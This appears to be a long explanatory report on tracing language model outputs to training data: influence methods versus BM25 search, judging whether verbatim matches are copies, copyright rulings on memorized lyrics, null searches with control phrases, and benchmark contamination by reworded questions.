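BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, but subtracting the score for a wrong answer from the score for the right one put it at an unfair disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the subtraction removes "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the right answer alone, BM25 improved substantially. BM25 also did better when the subtraction left the relevant word. For grammatical examples like "the boy hurt himself", with "herself" in the incorrect version, all of its top ten sentences had the target construction, compared with at most 30 percent for the influence methods.

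### How far the rankings agree

Retraining is rarely possible, so it would help to know how often a search and an influence method select the same documents. Anders and colleagues compared BM25 with EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, on the 100,000 web documents and 100 prompts described earlier. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the two top-100 lists shared an average of 11 documents. Two unrelated rankings would share an average of 0.1, so the agreement is far above chance, but most of the documents on each list are still missing from the other.

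The overlap was only 1 percent when plain gradients were used instead of EK-FAC. Part of the apparent disagreement between search and influence therefore comes from poor estimates of influence, and better estimates may reduce the disagreement further.

The disagreement is also asymmetric. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34 percent were in the influence method's top 1,000 and about 80 percent were in its top 20,000. Of the influence method's top 100, 28 percent were in BM25's top 1,000 and 65 percent were in its top 20,000.

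The averages hide large differences between prompts. The top three documents matched very closely for "Renewable energy sources include" but had nothing in common for "If you look closely, you will notice". This fits how BM25 works, since the second prompt has no subject to search for. For a prompt about opening a locked door, BM25's third result was about Scrum, a way of managing software projects. The influence method ranked that document 9,772nd.

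Anders and colleagues found the same general pattern in five other models, including Llama and Qwen. The developers of those models haven't published their training text, so nobody knows whether the models were trained on the documents. The study also ranked documents by the size of their estimated influence, regardless of whether it made the output more or less likely, and didn't check the estimates by retraining.

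The pairwise test by Schoenegger and Roth covered 12 methods and 35 fine-tuned models. Only methods that use the same kind of information, such as two gradient methods, consistently predicted each other's ordering of two documents more than 75 percent of the time. BM25 and the gradient methods predicted each other's ordering less than 65 percent of the time. This fits the study by Anders and colleagues, in which BM25 did poorly at telling influential documents from random ones.

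The two papers nevertheless give opposite advice. Anders and colleagues recommend filtering with BM25 before computing influence, while Schoenegger and Roth recommend filtering with a method of the same kind as the influence method, such as a simpler gradient method. The low agreement favors Schoenegger and Roth's advice when there is enough compute to run simple gradients over the corpus. For trillions of tokens there usually isn't, and the remaining option is to filter with BM25 and use a random sample as a check.

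Influence methods don't always agree with one another. Schoenegger and Roth found almost no correlation between the full document rankings from plain gradients and those from Hessian-adjusted gradients, even though the methods often agreed on which of two documents mattered more. Any claim that a document is influential should therefore include the method and its settings.

### Choosing a method by the question

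Researchers can check whether the training text supports an output by searching with BM25, adding an encoder if the wording may differ, and reading the results. Gradients don't help with this, because the answer doesn't depend on the model.

A normalized gradient method is suited to finding documents that would make the finished model more likely to produce an output, for example when choosing data for further training. Taking one training step on the method's top results and a separate one on BM25's shows how their effects compare. Measuring a few unrelated outputs as well helps show whether training on the documents teaches the model the fact or just makes a word more common in its outputs.

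Researchers can test which documents caused an output by choosing candidates with both kinds of ranking and retraining the model without them. This is practical for a fine-tuning stage or a small model. They should remove the candidates as a group, since other copies can make up for a single missing document. They should then compare the result with two controls, one retrained on all the documents and one retrained without an equal number of random documents. If retraining is impossible, they can still say from a BM25 result that the corpus contains text supporting the output, and from a gradient result that a particular method estimates a document to be influential.

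## Judging whether a verbatim match is a copy

A model copies a passage if it learned that particular sequence of words from its training text and repeats it. A verbatim match is evidence of copying, but it can have other explanations. To get from "these words are in the corpus" to "the model copied them from this page", someone has to establish five things:

1. The model trained on the text that contains the match. A match in Common Crawl or another substitute corpus doesn't establish this.
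2. The words didn't come from the prompt, or from a web page that the chatbot looked up before answering.
3. A writer who had never seen the passage would be unlikely to produce the same words.
4. The model learned the words from the matching documents. Models can sometimes complete a passage that their corpus doesn't contain, so this doesn't follow automatically.
5. No other document could have supplied the words.

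A researcher can search an index of the model's training corpus for the matching words and check the conversation log to see whether they were already in the model's context. Testing whether the model needed the matching documents to produce the text requires retraining, which is why Liu and colleagues warn against reading OLMoTrace's matches as causes. In practice, most arguments about copying are therefore about whether the match could be a coincidence.

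### How many matches chance would produce

The expected number of chance matches is the number of places in the corpus where a phrase could start, multiplied by the probability of the phrase starting at any one of them. The simplest estimate of that probability is the product of its words' relative frequencies in the corpus. OLMoTrace uses the same product to choose distinctive spans.

Take the ten-word phrase "it was one of the most important things in the", count each word as one token, and search 4.6 trillion tokens. The figures for the individual words are made up but realistic:

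| Word | Share of the corpus | Probability after the words before it |
|---|---|---|
| it | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| was | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| one | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| of | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| most | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| important | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| things | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| in | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| **Product** | 1.8 × 10⁻²³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| **Expected matches** | 0.00000000008 | about 60 |

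The phrase is so ordinary that any large collection of web text almost certainly contains it many times, but according to the middle column, we would have to search 12 billion corpora of this size to find it once. That estimate is too low because it treats each word as an independent draw. After "it was one of the", the word "most" is far more likely than its share of the corpus suggests. Taking the preceding words into account, as in the last column, raises the expected count by a factor of 750 billion.

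Duplication raises real counts further. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that a Pythia model had generated a 64-token run from a standard software license. That run occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

Merrill and colleagues also derived a limit that doesn't assume independence. Suppose that at a share r of the positions in a text, no next token has a probability above q. A new run of n tokens then matches any given run in the corpus with a probability of at most q^(rn), so in a corpus of N tokens

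$$\text{expected matches}\le N\,q^{\,rn}$$

They set r to 0.9 and q to about 0.29, which corresponds to 1.8 bits of uncertainty per token, based on the lowest losses that language models had reached on the Pile. With the same values, a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens gives these limits:

| Length of the run | Expected chance matches, at most |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 61 million |
| 20 tokens | 810 |
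| 26 tokens | 1 |
| 30 tokens | 0.01 |
| 40 tokens | 0.0000001 |

A ten-token match could easily be a coincidence, but a forty-token match almost certainly isn't, unless the text is formulaic. Judging a match by its length assumes that each word is uncertain given the words before it. This assumption fails for a license, where each word is nearly certain once the first few are in place. Merrill and colleagues, who make this assumption, acknowledge that it may be strong.

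Coincidental matches also become more likely as more answers are checked. A 450-token answer contains 441 ten-token runs, so a thousand such answers contain 441,000. Even if each run had only a one in 100,000 chance of matching by coincidence, about four would match. Reporting only the most striking match, without the number of answers searched, makes it look like stronger evidence of copying than it is.

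### Using human writing as a baseline

A better way to estimate how often matches occur by chance is to measure how often new human writing of the same kind matches the same corpus. This doesn't require modeling word probabilities, because the human text already contains the stock phrases and predictable sequences that make them hard to model.

Human text used for comparison must not be in the training corpus. Merrill and colleagues first tried the Pile's validation set, which its makers had held back from training. But a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4 percent occurred there in full, so they switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. They cut 500 of these to 1,000 tokens each and compared them with 500 documents of the same length that Pythia 12B had generated without a prompt.

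| Compared with the Pile | Pythia 12B | Newer human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2-token runs that are new | 8% | 5% |
| 10-token runs that are new | 93% | 98% |
| 100-token runs that are new | 99% | 100% |
| Average length of the longest match ending at each token | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Longest match | 376 tokens | 66 tokens |

At these rates, a 1,000-token human document contains about 20 ten-token runs that occur in the Pile, and a Pythia document of the same length contains about 70. A ten-token match in a model's output is therefore unremarkable. Only the excess over the human rate needs an explanation, and copying may not account for all of it. Many of Pythia's matches were licenses and boilerplate code, which Reddit posts and scientific papers rarely contain. Code written by humans would probably have matched the Pile more often than those posts and papers did. The matches also overlap, so a 64-token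 license passage adds 55 matching ten-token runs.

The best-known earlier study, RAVEN, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023), found nearly the reverse. Merrill and colleagues report that RAVEN's models, trained on at most 40 gigabytes of text, produced fewer new two-token runs than human text (2 to 3 percent against 6 percent) but more new long runs. They suggest that model and data scale may explain the difference. The choice of baseline may also explain some of it, since RAVEN used validation text. Pythia would also look more original than people if measured against the Pile's validation set.

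A model's settings can change the rate of verbatim matches by more than the difference between models and people. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks the next token, and at 0.5 only 71 percent of Pythia's ten-token runs were new. Larger models also matched more, with the average longest match rising from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia to 6.2 for the largest. A baseline for one model at one setting therefore doesn't apply to another model or setting.

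### Matches in ordinary use

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested commercial chatbots with 3,696 everyday prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post or a tutorial. The training corpora were private, so the researchers instead searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They measured the share of each answer that lay inside a match of at least 50 characters (roughly a dozen tokens), after discounting any words already in the prompt.

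The average share of overlapping text ranged from 7 percent for Google's Gemini models to 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged 27 percent. Rates were similar in tens of thousands of real conversations.

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues collected stories and explanations that Reddit users had written in response to the same prompts, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. All were newer than the models' training data and absent from the search corpus. The median human text had no match of 50 characters, but the reviews averaged over 7 percent overlap. The researchers therefore looked up the 135 reviews that overlapped with older text for at least 80 percent of their length. Of these, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other sites. Because a human baseline can itself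 contain plagiarism, the median is safer to use than the average.

This kind of baseline needs writing that is both newer than the corpus and certainly human. Such writing is hard to find for a recent corpus, because text posted since 2023 may come from a chatbot.

Aerni and colleagues also asked the models to write news articles about events from before and after the models' training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. They conclude that memorization has a strong effect, but the comparison can't isolate that effect because the search corpus has no articles about the later events. A human journalist's articles about those events would probably overlap less with the corpus too.

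Long matches are rare but much harder to dismiss. About 2.5 percent of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000 characters. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server.

### Whether new wording means originality

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, define a Creativity Index that is higher for texts with fewer and shorter matches. For a minimum length L, they compute the share of a text's words that aren't part of any match of at least L words. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of values of L.

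Using RedPajama as the corpus, they compared five models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat, with professional writers and well-known speakers:

| Kind of text (600 samples each) | How much higher humans scored |
|---|---|
| Novels | 52% |
| Poems | 31% |
| Speeches | 115% |
| Average | 66% |

The gaps are too large to be sampling noise, but they are between models and accomplished authors. Most people write less distinctively than Hemingway, so the gap with ordinary writers may be smaller. Training on human preferences also lowered the models' scores by 30 percent on average. That training may have taught them a uniform style, which produces matches even when the models copy no particular passage.

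A model can match a corpus more often than people do without having copied from it. RedPajama was too old to serve as a reference corpus for GPT-4, so Lu and colleagues built a new one by having three other models continue 150,000 sentences. Human novelists scored 30 percent higher than GPT-4 against that corpus, meaning that their writing matched it less. GPT-4 couldn't have copied text generated for the experiment, so its matches must come from shared habits of phrasing or from sources the models had in common.

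In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether rare wording is a good measure of creativity. Twenty-six professional writers made 8,618 judgments of expressions in short fiction by people and models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original and thought it made sense both by itself and in context. The researchers measured novelty against the OLMo models' training text.

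An increase of one standard deviation in novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer called an expression creative. About 91 percent of the judgments on the most novel quarter of expressions were still negative, but writers called only 7 percent of all expressions original, so most judgments would be negative anyway. Creative expressions with low novelty scores matter more for judging copies. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", from a human author. Familiar sequences of words can be original in their context, so a low novelty score is weak evidence that a writer or a model borrowed them.

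### What makes copying more or less likely

Length is the most useful sign of copying, as the calculation above shows. The rarity of the whole phrase, rather than of its individual words, is also useful. Aerni and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus generated "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Another match of similar length, "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", is a stock phrase, so it is weaker evidence of copying.

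Wuhrmann and colleagues label a matching six-token window "memorization" if it occurs fewer than five times in the corpus, and "frequently encountered text" if it occurs more than 50 times. They chose these limits arbitrarily, and "memorization" is too strong a label for such short windows, because a phrase that several writers could have written independently may well occur only once or twice in a corpus. A low count is good evidence of copying only when the match is also long.

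Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared facts. Anyone who writes about the Space Needle may mention the 1962 World's Fair. But if a page misprints the year as 1926 and misspells the architect's name, and a model repeats both mistakes, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Mapmakers have long added invented streets to their maps so that they can recognize copies.

Ten short matches are stronger evidence of copying if they all come from one page, in the same order, than if they come from ten unrelated pages, as happens with ordinary prose. Lu and colleagues measured how concentrated the matches were, counting close paraphrases too. They found that an average of 13 documents was enough to cover half the words of a model's text, compared with 41 for a human's.

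Three kinds of text weaken the case:

- Formulas, such as legal notices and greetings, leave the writer little choice. So does some code: Aerni and colleagues found matches made up of the five function calls needed to set up a particular kind of app.
- Quotations may well be copies, but a person would have copied them too. The models in that study quoted politicians and films, sometimes with the wrong attribution or none.
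- Phrases that many people have written independently are easy to invent, so a model may have done the same.

A high match count can mean many independent uses or many copies of one text. We can tell which by looking at the words around each match. People probably wrote the phrase independently if the surrounding sentences differ, but if those sentences are the same on every page, the pages are copies and count as a single source.

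### Why many copies hide the source

A model is more likely to memorize a passage that is repeated in its training data. Merrill and colleagues found that Pythia predicts the last token of a sequence better the more often that sequence occurs in the Pile. The passages a model is most likely to recite are therefore often the ones with the most copies, and searching the corpus can't identify a single page as their source.

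If 5,000 pages carry the same song lyrics, removing any one of them from the training data would probably change nothing. Gradient methods don't single out a source either, since identical passages have identical gradients and get the same score. Any difference in the pages' ranking would come from the other text on them.

Publication dates can show who wrote the words first, but the original may not be in the corpus. A variant in the wording sometimes narrows the search. If the output has a misheard line that appears on only 12 of the matching pages, the model probably learned the line from one or more of those 12. Without such a variant, we can claim at most that the model learned the passage from some of its copies.

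### Verbatim output as evidence in court

The rights holder of a text usually doesn't need to know which copy a model learned from. For example, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI on November 11, 2025, after GEMA, a German music rights society, sued over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple requests.

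According to PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and ruled out chance because the lyrics were so long and complex. It calculated no probability and, on this account, relied on no human baseline. That is reasonable for most of a song, but it would be a poor precedent for a single line such as "I will always love you", which many people have written without copying it.

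The court then went beyond what a match can show about training and held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the German exception for text and data mining covers assembling the training data but, in the court's view, not the training itself. The court rejected a separate claim that the chatbot had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the lyricists.

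The ruling is not final. MME (2026), a law firm, reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* still listed the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in September 2026.

On July 31, 2026, the same regional court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young". n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) describes the allegation that Suno's versions were barely distinguishable from the originals. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using some music, including "Forever Young", during development. Because of that admission, no corpus search was needed to show that Suno had used that song. This ruling isn't final either.

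The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court based its finding on people's ability to extract the originals from the model. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which still stores a work, though imperfectly. The newsletter says this directly contradicts the UK High Court's 2025 ruling in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The conflict is over whether a model itself counts as a copy of the works it learned from. A court could accept that a long verbatim output proves memorization and still side with either ruling on that point.

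## What a search that finds nothing shows

When a search of the training corpus finds no match for a sentence that a chatbot generated, the sentence may be new, or the corpus may contain it in a form that the search missed. The more likely the search is to find text that is in the corpus, the stronger the evidence that the sentence is new.

### Reasons for a missed match

This table lists common reasons for a miss, with a check for each.

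| Reason | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, case or spacing | The corpus has a curly apostrophe in "World's Fair" and the query has a straight one | Search for shorter pieces without punctuation, in both upper and lower case |
| Tokenization | The phrase follows a quotation mark in the corpus, which changes its first token | Drop the first and last words, or search by characters |
| Paraphrase | "Seattle put up the Space Needle for the world's fair" | Use BM25, an embedding search or a soft-matching tool such as SoftMatcha 2, and read the top results |
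| Translation | Only a German page states the fact | Translate the query, and search for names and numbers that stay the same |
| A training stage outside the index | The sentence occurs only in post-training data | Search for a sentence copied from each stage |
| A silent index failure | One part of the index didn't load | Search for control phrases known to be in the corpus |

Tokenization misses are easy to overlook because the query and the text look identical on screen. infini-gram mini matches characters, so it avoids these misses. Infini-gram and infini-gram mini both have indexes of the Pile and DCLM-baseline, so a user can run the same query with each tool and compare the counts.

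Searches for two phrases together need a separate check because the infini-gram service can return an estimated count of zero even when the phrases do occur together. Users can raise the sample size for the estimate to 500,000 documents and the maximum gap between the phrases to 1,000 tokens.

A search that leaves out a training stage can miss many matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's post-training data. The developers had reported the model's ZebraLogic score and have since fixed the error. A search of only the pretraining text could have missed these copies.

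### Choosing control phrases

A control phrase is text that the searcher knows is in the corpus. If the search can't find it, zero matches for another phrase are not evidence that the corpus lacks that phrase.

A common phrase is a weak control. "Natural language processing" has 2,078,696 matches in the full 12-part OLMo 2 index. If one part failed to load, the count would drop to about 1.9 million and still look normal, while a phrase that occurs only in the missing part would have no matches. Better controls are as rare and as long as the text being searched for, and come from many different documents.

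The number of controls matters too. If a search finds all of 30 randomly chosen controls, we can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 10 percent of such phrases. If it finds all of 100, the limit is about 3 percent.

Controls work best when copied from the original web page or book. A sentence copied from the search tool's display already has the punctuation and spacing of the indexed text, so it can't reveal whether these differ from the original.

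Some services have a built-in safeguard against searching an incomplete index. The search program behind Infini-News, a news search service at the University of Graz, starts only if its index and its file of document details identify the same corpus release and exactly the same parts. This check can't detect a missing apostrophe or a paraphrase, so users still need controls.

### Deleting text and training again

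Even a correct zero doesn't prove that the model composed the text without a source. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed this by deleting text from a corpus and retraining:

1. They trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of the web corpus FineWeb-Edu.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether it generated the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences.
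3. They slid a 50-token window over the corpus and deleted every window that shared a run of n tokens with any of these sequences. Setting n to 50 deletes only exact copies, while smaller values also delete partial ones.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and tested it on the deleted sequences.

The table shows the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

| Shared run that led to deletion | Share of the corpus kept | Deleted sequences the new model still completed |
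|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% |

Models with 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The strictest filter removed almost a third of the corpus, and the new model still completed 1,652 of the sequences.

Near-duplicates explain many of the completions that survived exact filtering. The filter deleted the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution but left in pages that quoted it with "state" in lower case or with an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public". Many other sequences came from web page templates. A genealogy site, for example, uses the same sentence for thousands of surnames, so deleting it for one surname leaves the versions for other surnames in the corpus.

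The stricter filters let through some text with overlaps shorter than the limit. When the limit was 20 tokens, the corpus could still contain matching runs of up to 19 tokens, and the new model completed the clause that makes the Constitution "the supreme Law of the Land".

The sequences that remained after the five-token filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and numbered headings. A model can continue a list like these without having been trained on that particular list. One sequence listed US presidents with their terms of office, which the model could have put together from facts on other pages.

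The evidence for near-duplicates comes from only six sequences, chosen at random, because comparing a sequence with the whole corpus took so much computation. The researchers found near-duplicates for all six, but they counted any passage that differed by fewer than 20 of its 50 tokens. Other evidence supports the explanation based on patterns. As the filter became stricter, models trained on different text could complete a growing share of the surviving sequences. The researchers found no completion that required anything more creative than continuing a pattern or reconstructing a passage from similar ones.

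The 40 percent figure applies only to passages that the first model could already reproduce verbatim, so it doesn't mean that 40 percent of verbatim output has no exact source. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the model could reproduce the openings of about half a percent of them, and many of those openings were boilerplate or famous quotations.

Retraining was also a noisy test for any single passage. The researchers trained five models on the corpus without exact copies. Each completed between 40 and 44 percent of the deleted sequences, but only 23 percent were completed by all five. If a model retrained once without a poem no longer reproduces it, the deletion may not be the reason.

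A model's failure to complete a text is also weak evidence that it didn't train on that text, since the model in this experiment couldn't continue most of its training documents from their openings. People often have to rely on such tests when the corpus is private. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) prompt a model with the start of a text, collect many continuations and measure how much they overlap with the real one. On Wikipedia passages written before or after GPT-3.5's training, the method scored at most 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, which is too low to settle whether a model trained on a particular passage.

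### Learning a text from altered copies

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues then tried the reverse experiment, teaching a model a text without ever showing it a long run of the original. They chose three passages of about 250 tokens that were newer than the training data of Gemma 2, a family of Google models. One was a Google blog post about its Willow quantum chip. They made 2,000 altered copies of each passage, fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on them, and tested whether the models could complete the original. They altered the copies in three ways:

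- **Chunks:** each copy kept one short piece of the passage and had random tokens everywhere else.
- **Dropped tokens:** random tokens replaced some of the originals throughout the passage.
- **Changed case:** random letters switched between upper and lower case.

Few models could reassemble the passage from 25-token pieces, and only some could even from 100-token pieces. This suggests that scattered quotations may not be enough to teach a model a whole article. But the test was harsh, because noise made up 90 percent of each copy that contained a 25-token piece.

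The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, completed the original text word for word even after training on copies with half their tokens dropped and replaced. Each copy had different gaps, so the model could learn from one copy the tokens missing from another.

Whether a search finds these copies depends on the length of the match it looks for. If each token has an even chance of surviving, a given ten-token run survives in about one copy in 1,000. Across 2,000 copies of a 250-token passage, about 470 such runs would remain, so a search for ten-token matches would find the source, but a search for 25-token matches almost certainly wouldn't. The researchers also used a version that drops tokens at fixed intervals, which guarantees that no run longer than a chosen length survives.

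Changing the case also worked, although the output's case often changed too, so the researchers ignored case when scoring it. This weakness comes mainly from searching by token. With Gemma 2's tokenizer, "This is a string, or is it?" and "this Is a sTRIng, or is It?" have no three consecutive tokens in common. A character search that ignores case would find every copy that differs only in case.

Training data often contains slightly altered copies of a text. Transcripts lose punctuation, scanned books contain misread words, and websites quote articles with small changes. A model that trains on many such copies could learn the original wording even if no copy is exact.

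### Defining "in the training data"

By a common definition, a text is part of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram of a chosen length with the corpus. The length varies between developers, who used runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3 and 50 characters for GPT-4 when they checked their training data for test questions.

No value of n includes every text a model learned and excludes every text it didn't. If n is 50, the definition excludes the Sixth Amendment passage that the retrained model recited from near-duplicates. If n is 10, it includes almost everything. Merrill and colleagues found that even documents written after the Pile was complete share ten-token runs with it, so the definition would wrongly count them as training data.

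Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that the definition ignores how developers made the corpus, and that a better measure of overlap wouldn't fix this. Nobody could have produced 2,000 altered copies of the Willow post without having the post. When we ask whether a developer used a text, the text's role in producing the training data matters. An index of the finished corpus doesn't record that role, but the developer's records of sources and processing steps might.

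Deleting text from the training data has the same problem. A developer could remove every exact copy of a song's lyrics, truthfully report that a search finds none, and still have a model that recites them. Retraining without the text, usually considered the most thorough way to make a model forget something, doesn't guarantee that the model will stop generating the text.

Claims based on a search should state only what the search established, such as "No run of 20 or more tokens from this passage occurs in the full OLMo 2 index," which someone else can check. Saying that the model wasn't trained on the passage is a much stronger claim, because it also requires ruling out paraphrases, translations and near-duplicates.

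### Reworded test questions

Reworded test questions can also get past the filters that developers use to keep test questions out of training data. Exact matching can't detect rewording, so the contamination rates that Xu and colleagues measured with infini-gram mini don't count reworded questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that differ in wording from a test question but would teach a model how to solve it. One question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The corpus contains a program that does this with different variable names and a different method. A model that learns from the program can answer the question, even though the program and the question share almost no text.

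The researchers computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its earlier training text. For each test question, they took up to 100 of the most similar examples from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. A stronger model then checked the examples the first had judged to be duplicates.

They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates:

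| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as used for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-gram match, as used for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The top result was a duplicate for just 28 percent of the CodeForces problems, so reading only that result would have missed most of the duplicates. Anyone who uses an embedding search to support a null result should therefore read well beyond the first few results.

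The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP one. Spiesberger and colleagues call both figures lower limits because the first judge missed up to 30 percent of some kinds of duplicate. But that judge also accepted up to 5.5 percent of pairs that weren't duplicates, and it looked at about 500 examples per problem. If three of every thousand pairs examined were wrongly accepted and got past the second judge, and these errors fell at random, 78 percent of problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. The MBPP result doesn't depend on a few pairs, because about 40 percent of the examples judged for each question counted as duplicates.

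A semantic duplicate may have been written independently of the test question. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and many programmers have written the function without having heard of MBPP. Finding a duplicate shows that the model could have learned the task from its training text, but it doesn't show that the benchmark leaked.

Training on reworded test questions can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded questions from half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than for models fine-tuned without them. The 10,000 training examples included four duplicates of each of 125 questions. The researchers had estimated the same rate per question for MBPP in Olmo 3's data, but here the duplicates together made up 5 percent of the examples, a large share for one benchmark. In a separate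 test, fine-tuning on examples that were only similar to MuSR questions hardly changed the score.

In an embedding search of the Olmo 3 data, the highest similarity to any MuSR question was about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read the closest matches. However, the search covered only 1 percent of the text from the earlier training stages.

### A search for invented languages

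In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of invented languages and asked them to write or translate. One correct translation is "Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx." To show that the models were following the rules, the researchers needed a null result to rule out memorized answers.

The researchers ran 19 searches over eight corpora with infini-gram. Two showed that the indexes were working and contained relevant material. "Natural language processing" had matches in every corpus, and "conlang OR constructed language" had 420,915 matches in OLMo 2's training text. The other 17 were for complete answers, parts of answers, phrases from the prompts and paraphrases of individual rules. Sixteen had no matches in any corpus.

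The exception was a paraphrase of one rule, "0 is the word boundary OR 0 is the space symbol", which had between one and four matches in six corpora. The researchers read the matches they could retrieve, which came from a manual for embroidery software and a forum answer about email links. In the forum answer, the matching zero is the end of "%20", the code for a space in a link. The researchers were right to read the matches, since a count of four alone could have looked like a leak.

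They also report a "recovered prefix" for each answer, which they define as the longest opening part of a text that occurs in the corpus. But for the translation above, the recovered text is "tojx.", which comes from the end. This matches how infini-gram makes predictions, which Liu and colleagues describe as looking for the longest run at the end of the prompt that occurs in the corpus. The measure can therefore miss copying. If a model recited a whole paragraph and then added one invented word, the recovered text might be only a few letters long. Finding the longest match from every position, as OLMoTrace does, would avoid this problem.

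The researchers also used infini-gram to predict the next token at 12 points in the prompts and answers. Across all the corpora, only one prediction was a token from the correct continuation, and it wasn't the token that came next.

The null result is strongest for the invented words. A string such as "gjyqazkjx" has no synonyms or translations, so exact search suits it, and the researchers tried it with and without hyphens. A better control would have been an equally strange string known to be in the corpus, such as a product code. The null result is weaker for phrases such as "word order parity rule", because the researchers made up that name and someone else describing the same rule would probably use other words.

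The eight corpora also overlap, so searching all of them adds less than it seems to. DCLM-baseline, for example, makes up most of the OLMo 2 text. OLMo was the only model in the study with published training data. For GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, the searches covered substitute corpora and none of the private post-training data. Zimmerman and colleagues mention that ChatGPT seemed to recall part of a rule weeks after an early test, and acknowledge that they can't completely rule out earlier exposure.

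The searches make it very unlikely that OLMo recited these particular answers. It may still have learned how to do such tasks from similar exercises, which the many pages about constructed languages may well contain. An embedding search for the closest exercises would help show whether it did. Generating new random words for every test is an easier way to rule out recitation than searching, because the correct answers then can't be in any corpus.

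## Getting from corpus counts to causes

A search for one output shows whether the corpus contains text like it. Running the same search for thousands of questions shows whether a model does better on subjects that its corpus mentions more often. It usually does, but these subjects also tend to be easier for other reasons, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the matching text caused the better answers.

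### What counts predict

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers appear in the Pile and tested the arithmetic of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on that corpus. In one test, the model was shown two worked examples and then asked to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. It got 36 percent of the answers right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth. On addition, it got 88 percent right and the gap was 17 points.

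Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile, so GPT-J had many chances to learn what they mean. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about as well on 23 as on 24, whereas GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. But the most common numbers probably include 10 and 20, which are easy for anyone to multiply. This ease is a confounder, meaning that it affects both how often a number appears and how accurately the model multiplies it. The paper makes no causal claim and says that confounders may remain.

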